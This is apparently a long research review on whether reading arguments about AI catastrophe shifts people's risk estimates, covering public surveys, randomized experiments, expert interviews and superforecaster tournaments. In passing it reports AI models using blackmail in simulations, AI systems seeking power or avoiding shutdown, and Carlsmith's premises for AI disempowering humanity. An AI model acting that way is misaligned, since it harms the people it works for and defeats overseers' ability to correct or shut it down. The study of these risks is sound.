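Asking for percentages doesn't guarantee consistent answers either. In earlier work by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, the median American respondent gave a 15% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was around 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's graduates gave 2% for the same event. This 13-point difference is ten times the average rise in AI Impacts' study and may come from the samples, the wording or both.

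### How surveys of AI researchers word the question

Experts may be less sensitive to format. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, said the team was surprised by the size of the effect on the public but thought the tournament's participants were less vulnerable. Most of the experts already had considered views, and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that the effect on experts could be far smaller than the effect on the public and still be large, for example if answering in odds lowered their estimates by a factor of ten thousand. When Rodriguez and Harris published the interview in September 2024, the institute had not yet tried the method on either group.

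AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers offer some evidence about wording, though not about odds. The first survey asked about an "extremely bad" long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence, with extinction as an example. The third, which 2,778 researchers answered, asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5% both times. This might mean that a change of wording doesn't alter researchers' views much, but 5% is also a convenient round number for something unlikely yet worth worrying about. Their predictions of when advanced AI will arrive seem less stable. A commenter on AI Impacts' list of arguments says that slight changes in wording shifted them by 20 years.

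Some researchers object to the survey questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the third survey, partly because respondents had to assume for some questions that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

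Dietterich's point also applies to Grace and Young's poll of the public, which asked what would happen *if* humanity develops very advanced AI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that such AI will ever exist, and a 10% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it did. She should answer 10% to the poll's question, but 5% to a question about the overall chance of an AI catastrophe. Leaving out the "if" would lower her answer by 5 points, or 0.75 in log-odds, without changing her beliefs. An average argument in the poll moved people by about a quarter as many points and a tenth as much in log-odds.

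A before-and-after study normally uses the same wording and format both times, so these differences cannot by themselves explain why estimates rise. They can still affect how large the rise appears. Suppose an argument doubles the odds that each reader gives to catastrophe. A reader who started at 2% would now answer 3.9%, a rise of almost 2 percentage points. If the researcher had asked her for odds instead and she had started at 1 in 30 million, she would now answer 1 in 15 million, a rise that rounds to zero percentage points.

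## Randomized experiments with articles and headlines

AI Impacts' main poll had about 45 readers per text, too few to show much about any one argument. Other researchers have run randomized experiments with hundreds of people in each group. These are better at showing whether a text about catastrophe changes people's views, but most measured something other than how likely people think a catastrophe is.

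### Five headlines about catastrophe

Critics often complain that talk of human extinction distracts the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested this claim in 2024 in three preregistered experiments, meaning they recorded their hypotheses in advance (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). They used Prolific, as the Existential Risk Observatory had, to recruit 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

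Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductory texts, one group about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks and the third about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times, to keep style and political slant constant.

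In February, participants rated AI's "capability", or how likely it was that AI would cause or be capable of causing a given problem. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up how likely a problem is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately about likelihood (whether the problem would occur within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). In June they asked all three questions. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating.

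| Rating | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
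| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values need adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and about three would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold even if none were true.

The headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, or 7% of the scale's range. The same rise would occur if 28 readers in 100 moved up one step and the rest stayed where they were. The June effect was about 3% of the range of the ten-point scale, and after adjustment it could easily be due to chance. A small effect is unsurprising, since five headlines contain far less argument than an article.

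Some of the rise may have little to do with existential risk. The same headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by about two-thirds as much in February and half as much in June, though the June result is uncertain. People who have just read that AI might end humanity may think worse of AI in general, or they may give the answers they think the researchers want (a demand effect). Comparing them with a control group that read nothing cannot rule out either explanation. The group that read about immediate risks would be a better comparison, because it also saw five alarming headlines about AI. If the existential-risk group still gave higher ratings for existential risk, the difference would have to come from what the headlines were about.

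The May and June results on distraction differ. In May, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less, but this result narrowly missed significance after adjustment. In June, with a larger sample, the effect was close to zero and had the opposite sign. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right for what they measured. But people can rate every problem highly, whereas the critics are worried about attention and money, which are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals and considers the effects on funding and regulation an open question.

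### Fearful and hopeful articles

An MSc dissertation at the University of Oxford used whole articles instead of headlines. It randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe if people misused them or they got out of control. The fearful version covered only the risks. The hopeful version emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

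Participants rated existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high) and estimated how likely an existential catastrophe was within five years and within ten. The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one, and the likelihood estimates followed the same pattern. The differences were statistically significant. The author's online summary does not give the average estimates, so it shows the direction of the effect on estimated probability but not its size.

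The summary reports that 9% of those who read the fearful article chose the highest rating on the seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The share choosing the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. If the four groups were the same size, about 27 readers of the article and 6 people in the control group chose the highest rating, a difference that chance would very rarely produce. The article therefore changed the shares at both ends of the scale, as well as the average rating.

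Readers of the fearful article also found it less credible than readers of the other versions found theirs. The author used a mediation analysis, which divides a text's total effect into separate paths, to estimate how fear and credibility each affected risk ratings. Frightened people rated the risk higher, and so did people who believed what they read. The fearful article therefore raised ratings through fear but lowered them through reduced credibility. If, hypothetically, fear added 1 point to the average rating and lower credibility took away 0.3, the article would have raised it by 0.7 overall. An equally frightening but more believable article should then have had a larger effect.

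This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the fearful article raised perceived risk. The author randomized which article people read, but not how frightening or credible they found it. Someone who already thought AI was dangerous would probably find the article more frightening and more credible, and would also rate the risk higher afterwards, so the same correlations would appear even if neither fear nor credibility changed anyone's mind.

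The study also used only one article of each kind. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory asked whether some other property of the articles might explain the differences in their effects. The author, who had written all three to keep them comparable, agreed that they differed in other ways. Partly for this reason, she had asked participants which emotions they felt. But these answers cannot fully solve the problem, since a vivid example or a better opening paragraph could make an article both more frightening and more persuasive.

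The author says that this was her first study of this kind, that she had only a summer to write it up, and that she had trouble choosing between statistical methods. She also says she tested too many things without robust hypotheses, and asks readers to interpret the results with some caution. Lightspeed Grants partly funded the survey, which was meant to find out how best to communicate the risks. None of this casts much doubt on the finding that an article devoted entirely to danger makes people think the danger is greater. It matters more for the analysis of fear and credibility, where different statistical choices could give different answers.

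### The Doomsday packet

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether people see AI differently when a text describes it in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks". Americans with no background in computer science read seven or eight pages about either large language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest products and videos. Half of the texts used human terms and half avoided them, but the wording had little or no effect on readers' views.

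That result would be hard to interpret if nothing people read in one session could change their views, so Hou and colleagues tested this by giving another group a "Doomsday" packet about severe risks from AI. The packet contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety overview of catastrophic AI risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which AI models used blackmail. An earlier American experiment, in which people read articles about AI's benefits or its risks, had suggested that such material could influence opinion.

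The analysis included only participants who correctly answered at least seven of nine questions about the texts. Of the 100 people who read the Doomsday packet, 97 passed, as did 718 of the 800 who read the neutral ones. Because of this test, the participants included were more likely to have read the material than those in most online surveys.

All participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. The table shows the average changes on three five-point scales. Each neutral column has two figures, one for the version that used human terms and one for the version that avoided them.

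| Outcome | Doomsday | Language models | Recommendation systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on society (higher is more positive) | −0.40 | +0.13, +0.13 | +0.10, +0.05 |
| Confidence in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.18, +0.27 | +0.16, +0.13 |
| Agreement that people may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.29, −0.41 | −0.75, −0.69 |

Hou and colleagues ran a randomized experiment, but they analyzed the Doomsday group by itself, comparing its answers before and after the packet. They used Bayes factors, which divide the probability of the data if the packet had an effect by their probability if it had none. A factor above 10 counts as strong evidence of an effect, and one between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's impact on society, 37 for safety testing and 0.7 for loss of control.

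Surprisingly, after reading several pages about AI systems seeking power and blackmailing executives, participants agreed slightly less with statements about humans losing control. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues used different statements in the two surveys, and the later ones were more extreme. The statements before the reading were that AI can influence people's opinions, that people may come to rely on it too much, and that it may become harder to override. The statements afterwards were that AI may act in ways nobody fully understands, that it may do harm people cannot control, and that people may become unable to turn it off. Someone whose views never changed could easily agree with the first set and doubt the second.

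The neutral groups can be used to correct for this because they answered the same questions in the same order. Their agreement fell by about 0.5 points on average, while the Doomsday group's fell by 0.14, so the Doomsday group ended up about 0.4 points more worried than it would otherwise have been. This reverses the apparent direction of the result. Hou and colleagues did not make this comparison, because they included the Doomsday packet only to check that reading could change people's views.

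The size of the effect depends on which neutral packets are used for comparison. The difference is about 0.2 points when compared with the packets on language models and nearly 0.6 when compared with those on recommendation systems. One likely reason is that the language-model packets included an article about how nobody knows exactly why these models work. That would make readers more inclined to agree that AI may act in ways nobody fully understands, so these packets weren't entirely neutral on the question. If individual changes varied about as much in every group, the 0.2-point difference would be a little over two standard errors from zero. This is reasonable evidence that the Doomsday packet increased worry about losing control, but it is much weaker than the evidence for the other two outcomes.

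The safety-testing questions also changed between the surveys. The first set included whether testing can prevent hacking, and the second included whether it can prevent false statements. Confidence rose in all four neutral groups, so the before-and-after drop of 0.32 points probably understates the effect of the Doomsday packet. Relative to the neutral groups, confidence fell by about 0.5 points. The question about AI's impact on society was the same in both surveys, and the difference from the neutral groups was also about 0.5 points.

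Hou and colleagues treat a change of half a point, an eighth of the range of a five-point scale, as a small but meaningful effect. They chose this threshold partly based on the changes they had observed with each packet. The very large Bayes factor for AI's impact on society means there was almost certainly some change, but even a small change can produce a very large factor if it is consistent enough. There was also moderate evidence that the packet had no effect on whether people expected or wanted AI to replace human workers. Readers evidently didn't give more alarmed answers to every question, as they might have if they were only trying to please the researchers.

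### Persuading people and moving them to act

Campaigners may care more about whether people sign a petition or call their representative than about what they believe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages were about jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

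Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and campaigning organisations including the Seismic Foundation, conclude that existential risk is an ineffective theme for engaging the public. Part of their explanation is that people tend to avoid reminders of death and so may dismiss the message.

Their test does not support such a strong conclusion. When people must choose between messages, one theme will always come last, and the ranking could be the same whether all 18 messages doubled the number of people willing to sign a petition or none had any effect. Trippenbach and colleagues also did not ask people how likely they thought a catastrophe was, or observe whether anyone took action. The idea that people shut out messages about extinction fits poorly with the Oxford experiment, in which the most frightening article raised perceived risk the most.

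An argument can persuade people without leading them to act. Someone may accept that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, see nothing useful she can do about it, and campaign instead for a safer road outside her child's school. A message about jobs could also lead her to write to her representative without changing her estimate of extinction risk.

The Oxford experiment offers some evidence that support for action does not always rise with perceived risk. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, which raised perceived risk the least, though the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. According to the author, the hopeful article succeeded partly because it made regulation seem more likely to work. The fearful article, however, had the largest effect on support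 for a six-month pause in some AI development.

Other experiments have measured support for AI or its regulation, but not the perceived risk of catastrophe. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people who read a text presenting AI as a "Pandora's box" supported AI less than people who read about social progress. Pictures, including menacing AIs from films, had no effect. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that positive messages about AI's environmental effects reduced support for regulation. These results show that short texts can shift opinions about policy, but people may want less AI, or more regulation of it, for many reasons other than fear of extinction.

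### Concern, agreement and probability

The experiments also differ in whether they measured concern, agreement or probability. A person's concern about an outcome depends partly on how likely she thinks it is, but also on how bad it would be and how often she thinks about it. For example, watching a film about an asteroid hitting the Earth would make most people more worried about asteroids, even if they gave the same odds of an impact as before.

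In the Observatory's April 2023 surveys, Yudkowsky's article and the one by Barten and Yampolskiy raised average concern equally, but Yudkowsky's raised the average risk estimate nearly three times as much, a difference that asking only about concern would have missed.

News about research can blur this distinction. The University of Zurich's press release about Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, says that texts about existential threats amplified people's "fears". But the effects in the table above are on people's beliefs about what AI would cause or be capable of causing. Someone can think AI is capable of destroying humanity and be confident that it won't, just as they can with nuclear weapons.

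Another reason agreement is a poor guide to probability is that the statements about losing control in Hou and colleagues' surveys mostly concern what "may" happen. A person who puts the chance at 2% and a person who puts it at 60% can both strongly agree that humans may become unable to turn off advanced AI, so an argument that moved someone from 2% to 60% might not change her answer. Someone who had thought the idea absurd could switch from disagreeing to agreeing after raising her estimate from almost nothing to 1%.

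Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely various outcomes were within ten years, but on a scale from 1 to 10, so the answers aren't probabilities. One participant might use a 3 to mean 30%, and another to mean 1%. Differences between groups can show that people came to think an outcome more likely, but there is no good way to convert them into percentage points or log-odds. In the text of their article, Hoes and Gilardi also report the headlines' effects only on ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk, not on ratings of how likely that risk is.

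Of these experiments, the Oxford dissertation bears most directly on probability, because it compared participants' five- and ten-year estimates with those of a control group. But these periods are much shorter than the century in the Observatory's question, and a person could sharply raise her estimate for 2100 while still expecting very little to happen in the next five years. Hou and colleagues found that reading about catastrophe can worsen people's opinion of AI, but their results do not show whether anyone's risk estimate changed.

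An experiment as large as Hoes and Gilardi's could measure the effect on probability estimates fairly well if it asked participants for a percentage. Their June experiment had about 1,200 people in each group, assuming equal groups. If individual estimates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 1 point, and the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 3 points. It could reliably detect a rise like the 7 points the Observatory found in December 2022, but not one like the 1.3 points in AI Impacts' poll. For an 80% chance of detecting the smaller rise, each group would need roughly 5,800 people.

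## Experts and forecasters who read the case for risk

Most people in the studies above had probably thought little about AI risk before taking part. Experts should be better at recognising bad arguments, but they may also have heard the arguments before and have a position to defend. It isn't obvious whether reading the case for risk should move them more or less than it moves the public.

Only one study of experts or forecasters randomly assigned what they read. In most of the others, participants also talked to an interviewer or argued with each other, so those studies can't isolate the effect of reading.

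### Field's reading experiment

Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied, about 10%, rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, including that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly and that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. Each participant then spent a few minutes reading one of four randomly assigned texts. The 87 who continued past the reading rated the same statements again.

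The first text was an excerpt from "Of Myths and Moonshine" by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. The second was from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a dramatic near future. The third, by the computer scientist Bill Joy, warns about the dangers of technology, mostly technologies other than AI. The fourth was the baseline, the WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI.

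After reading, participants agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that AI researchers should be concerned about them. Neither change was statistically significant, and people reacted similarly to very different texts. Field takes this as support for the idea that experts' worldviews are stable and hard to change.

Field's experiment was too small to reliably detect a modest difference between texts. It had about 22 people per text, and answers to a typical statement had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. With those numbers, a comparison of final ratings between two texts had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about one point. Hou and colleagues' Doomsday packet shifted the public's answers by about half a point relative to neutral texts, and Field's experiment would have missed an effect of that size about 72% of the time.

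Comparing how much each person's rating changed would be more precise because it removes differences that existed before the reading. If first and second ratings correlated at 0.8, the smallest reliably detectable difference would fall to about 0.6 points, which is still larger than the effect of the Doomsday packet.

Some answers also had little room to rise. Before reading anything, 77% of participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and the average rating was 3.92 out of 5. The loss of 24 participants could also have biased the results. If people who disliked an alarming text were more likely to abandon the survey, its remaining readers would seem more receptive than the original group was.

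Several comments suggest that participants understood what they read and rejected it. One participant compared a text's extrapolation of AI progress to Ray Kurzweil's predictions about computers matching the brain. Another pointed out that the trend toward smaller transistors, if extended far enough, would give transistors smaller than physics allows. Reading more of the same text probably wouldn't have answered these objections to its argument.

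### Familiarity and concern

Field also asked participants how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. Twenty-one percent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The paper's abstract mistakenly describes the 21% as the share who had heard of it.

People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), and differences in familiarity would account for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Among participants familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn off badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But fewer than a quarter of participants were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15% represents only three or four people.

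The correlations don't show that reading about AI safety makes experts more concerned, since skeptics have little reason to study the subject. The sample also included AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded Field's work. They made up only 9% of it, but their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics.

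Such a small group can produce most of a weak correlation. Suppose the safety researchers' familiarity with instrumental convergence averaged 2 points higher than everyone else's on a five-step scale, and familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.4 across all respondents. The correlation would then be about −0.17 even if knowing the idea had no effect on concern within either group.

Field's experiment with randomized texts tested more directly whether learning the arguments makes experts more worried, and the texts had no clear effect. But participants read an excerpt for only a few minutes, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect from studying the literature at length.

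### Interviews and reading lists from 2022

In February and March 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. The researchers were divided on both arguments. Gates asked 58 of them whether the interview had changed their mind about anything, and 24 said yes. That share probably overstates how persuasive the interviews were, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds.

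Five to six months later, according to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers to ask whether the interview had "a lasting effect" on their beliefs. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said it had, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

These figures are much more encouraging for advocates of AI safety than Field's, but they cover any lasting effect, so they could include researchers who came away convinced that worries about AI are silly. Gates also didn't ask for a probability before and after, and Graham and Coppock found that people often exaggerate how much their opinions have changed.

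The sample was also unusual because, according to Gates, few people replied to the invitation and those who did tended to be friendly. Friendly people may be more willing to consider an unfamiliar argument, or to tell the interviewer that the conversation was worthwhile. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, which should have reduced self-selection by people already interested in the subject.

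In a conversation, unlike in an article, Gates could explain an unclear point or answer an objection. Of 30 researchers who said at some point that AI with roughly human abilities would never exist, nine also estimated when it might arrive. In the four transcripts that Gates's team checked, the estimate came after the denial, so these researchers may have changed their minds as they talked.

The interviews are now mainly of historical interest, because few researchers today would be as new to the subject as those interviewed. Among researchers who expected such AI eventually, only 32% gave a date within the next 50 years, and 24% had never heard of AI safety.

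Some of the materials that AI safety advocates liked best in 2022 did not appeal to machine-learning researchers. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) had roughly 28 researchers rate eight readings and talks by how much they liked them, agreed with them and learned from them. A series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ranked first, and a talk by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who presents a detailed argument for existential risk, ranked last. Participants complained about philosophical approaches, an emphasis on fear and a lack of empirical evidence.

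The ranking is a poor guide to which materials change minds, and Gates acknowledged having no data on what researchers thought after reading the different materials. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Gates and Burns's post noticed that Steinhardt never explicitly claims in his series that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Researchers may have agreed with the series because they had to accept so little. Another commenter suspected that the author's status mattered, and suggested testing this by putting the names of respected machine-learning researchers on the unpopular essays.

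Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine" came fifth of the eight, but Field's participants found it the most convincing text. This suggests that Field could have chosen stronger materials for machine-learning researchers.

### Superforecasters review Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith wrote a report on whether AI systems that seek power threaten humanity's future. It divides the argument into six premises and assigns each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer and a major funder of AI safety work, recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for superforecasters to review the report and make their own estimates.

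In September 2022, 21 superforecasters read a report making the case for risk, each working alone. Their median estimate of an existential catastrophe was 0.3%. The median among the ten who were also AI experts was lower, at about 0.15%. None of them gave an estimate before reading the report, so its effect on their views is unknown. Someone who answered 0.3% might have started at 0.01% and found the report persuasive, or started at 3% and found it weak.

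Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where superforecasters could challenge one another. Others joined, and by May 2023 the median had risen to 1%, more than three times the original figure. The increase could have come from discussion, the new participants or eight months of news about AI. The table compares the final medians with Carlsmith's original estimates.

| Premise, each assuming those above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
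|---|---|---|
| By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 80% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still seem worth deploying | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause great damage | 65% | 25% |
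| This will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters found the first half of the argument more plausible than Carlsmith did. Multiplying the first three figures gives 42% for them and 21% for him. They were much more skeptical of the second half, which covers what would happen after people deployed such systems. Multiplying the last three figures gives 0.5% for them and 25% for him. If they had accepted Carlsmith's last three figures, their overall estimate would have been about 10%, twice his. This calculation is rough, because multiplying all six of their medians gives 0.2%, less than the 1% they gave as an overall estimate.

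The superforecasters thought people would probably build powerful AI and have trouble controlling its goals, but that society would usually prevent the trouble from becoming a permanent disaster. This level of detail shows that their low estimates didn't come from dismissing powerful AI as science fiction. Part of the difference is about values rather than prediction, since the last premise is about how bad it would be for AI systems to take power from people.

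Carlsmith read the reviews, and their arguments didn't change his view much either. But he became somewhat more skeptical of his own reasoning after learning that superforecasters tend to give lower risk estimates than his even after engaging with his argument.

### Months of discussion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, also mixed reading with discussion. Specialists and superforecasters had incentives to share their best arguments, but Karger and colleagues found that neither side materially changed the other's views. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

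In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside dozens of other questions was too little time to absorb them. Some of the people making the case may also have been badly prepared. One participant admitted spending so long on LessWrong, where people take AI risk seriously, that they had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent advances were hype.

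The background material, which included an estimate of 10% from the philosopher Toby Ord, may also have influenced the answers. One participant, who gave 22% for extinction by AI, suspected that others had treated Ord's figure as the extreme view and hadn't wanted to go above it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project gave participants much more time. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, while the median concerned participant spent 31. The institute first asked the skeptics to read Holden Karnofsky's essay series on why this century may be the most important in history. Skeptics and concerned participants then debated on a forum and held one-on-one calls every two weeks, and most skeptics attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists.

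The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the other group's fell from 25% to 20%. This closed about a fifth of the gap in percentage points but only 8% of it in log-odds. The skeptics hardly moved as a group. Five raised their estimates because they had changed their minds, four lowered theirs, and the mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but arguments can explain only part of the decline. Three of the six said they had become more hopeful because the public and governments were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The fourth said they better understood how often other species died out after humans appeared. The fifth now thought that AI might take over without causing an existential catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason.

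The project can't show the effect of the reading alone. The institute assigned the Karnofsky essays as preparation, so some skeptics may have read them before giving their first estimates, in which case comparing those with later estimates would miss any effect of the essays. Even if the skeptics read everything afterwards, the effect of the reading can't be separated from that of the calls and forum debates. These discussions also brought together people who disagreed, so they can't show what happens when people who already share a concern about AI talk to each other, which is when group polarization is most likely.

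### Why so few changed their minds

Low statistical power is a good explanation of Field's result but a poor one for the 2023 project's. That project had only eleven people in each group, too few to measure a small average change precisely. But the groups' medians still differed by a factor of about 170 at the end, which is too large a gap to plausibly attribute to chance.

Prior exposure probably matters more. An argument should move a reasonable person most the first time she hears it, because hearing it again adds no new evidence. The institute recruited its skeptics from tournament participants who put the chance of extinction by AI below 1%, so it selected people who were still not alarmed after four months of discussion. Their resistance in 2023 is therefore weak evidence of how superforecasters, or anyone else, would respond to a first exposure.

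If prior exposure is the main reason, newcomers should move more than people who already know the arguments. Gates's interviews provide slight, uncertain evidence of this. According to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, newcomers may have been more likely to report a lasting effect. Researchers who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were more sympathetic to the arguments, but this could also be because sympathetic people are more likely to look into the subject. A third of Field's participants had never heard of the AI alignment problem or knew only its name, so not all of them were familiar with the arguments either.

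Weak materials could explain why a few minutes with an excerpt changed little, but they are a less likely explanation in the 2023 project, where the skeptics had essays to read and weeks to question specialists. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason the groups disagreed.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the groups had different worldviews. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants put more weight on such arguments, and on the fact that the arrival of humans often led to the extinction of less intelligent animals. An essay on AI is unlikely to change how much a person generally trusts long chains of reasoning.

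People who study other disputed questions also tend to keep their positions. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had worked with opponents to test their disagreements. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

In these studies, a reader's estimate might barely change either because the reader was stubborn or because the argument was weak, and each side in the 2023 project could choose the explanation that made it look better.

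The forecasters' record since then offers a little evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, an analysis of 38 tournament questions that now have answers, found that superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given a 9.3% probability to the result that AI achieved on MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving, while domain experts had given it 21.4%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the figures were 7.2% and 25%.

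This should reduce confidence in superforecasters' judgments about AI, but it doesn't show that their estimates of extinction were too low. In the 2023 project, the skeptics gave a median 90% chance that AI would surpass people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed far more about what would follow. The median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant in 2045. But the groups gave fairly similar chances, 30% and 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years that included extinction and a collapse in human well-being.

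The skeptics said they would become more worried if AI systems demonstrated dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Seeing what AI systems do may sway them more than reading further arguments. Their estimates from 2022 and 2023 therefore record how they responded to the arguments at the time, and are a less reliable guide to what they would say today.

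## Talks and courses measured before and after

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited skeptics to study AI risk for its project, but people who attend a public talk or take a course on the subject have chosen to hear about it, and many are already worried. Their responses may therefore resemble those of people entering the AI safety field.

### The Harvard book talk

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superhuman AI. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised the case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then interviewed him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

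Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after the event. They asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded by outside intervention. The question had no time frame, and people chose from seven probability ranges.

Among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with each range counted as its midpoint. The rise in percentage points was nearly the same as in the Existential Risk Observatory's December 2022 study, but it was only about half as large in log-odds (0.26 compared with 0.49) because the Harvard audience started near 50%.

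The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares describe as a rise from 50% to 70%. That is three times the rise in the mean. Because people answered in ranges, the median would appear to rise 20 points even if the middle person had only moved from 58% to 62%. The mean is the better guide here, though it also depends on the midpoints of the ranges.

Of the 35 people who chose a different range afterwards, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one. Kestin and Soares calculate that this result is 3,734 times as likely under the best-fitting hypothesis as it would be if rises and falls were equally common. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation, but the calculation can't show whether people were persuaded or were just being polite.

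The audience also became more confident in their estimates, with the share who were very or completely confident rising from 17% to 28%. People whose estimates rose tended to gain more confidence. Kestin and Soares take this as evidence that people really changed their beliefs, but it is weak evidence because an hour of attention to almost any subject could make people feel they understand it better. The largest gains were among people who had known little about the arguments, and an hour with one advocate gave them little basis for being certain of their estimates.

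### Who came, who answered and what they assumed

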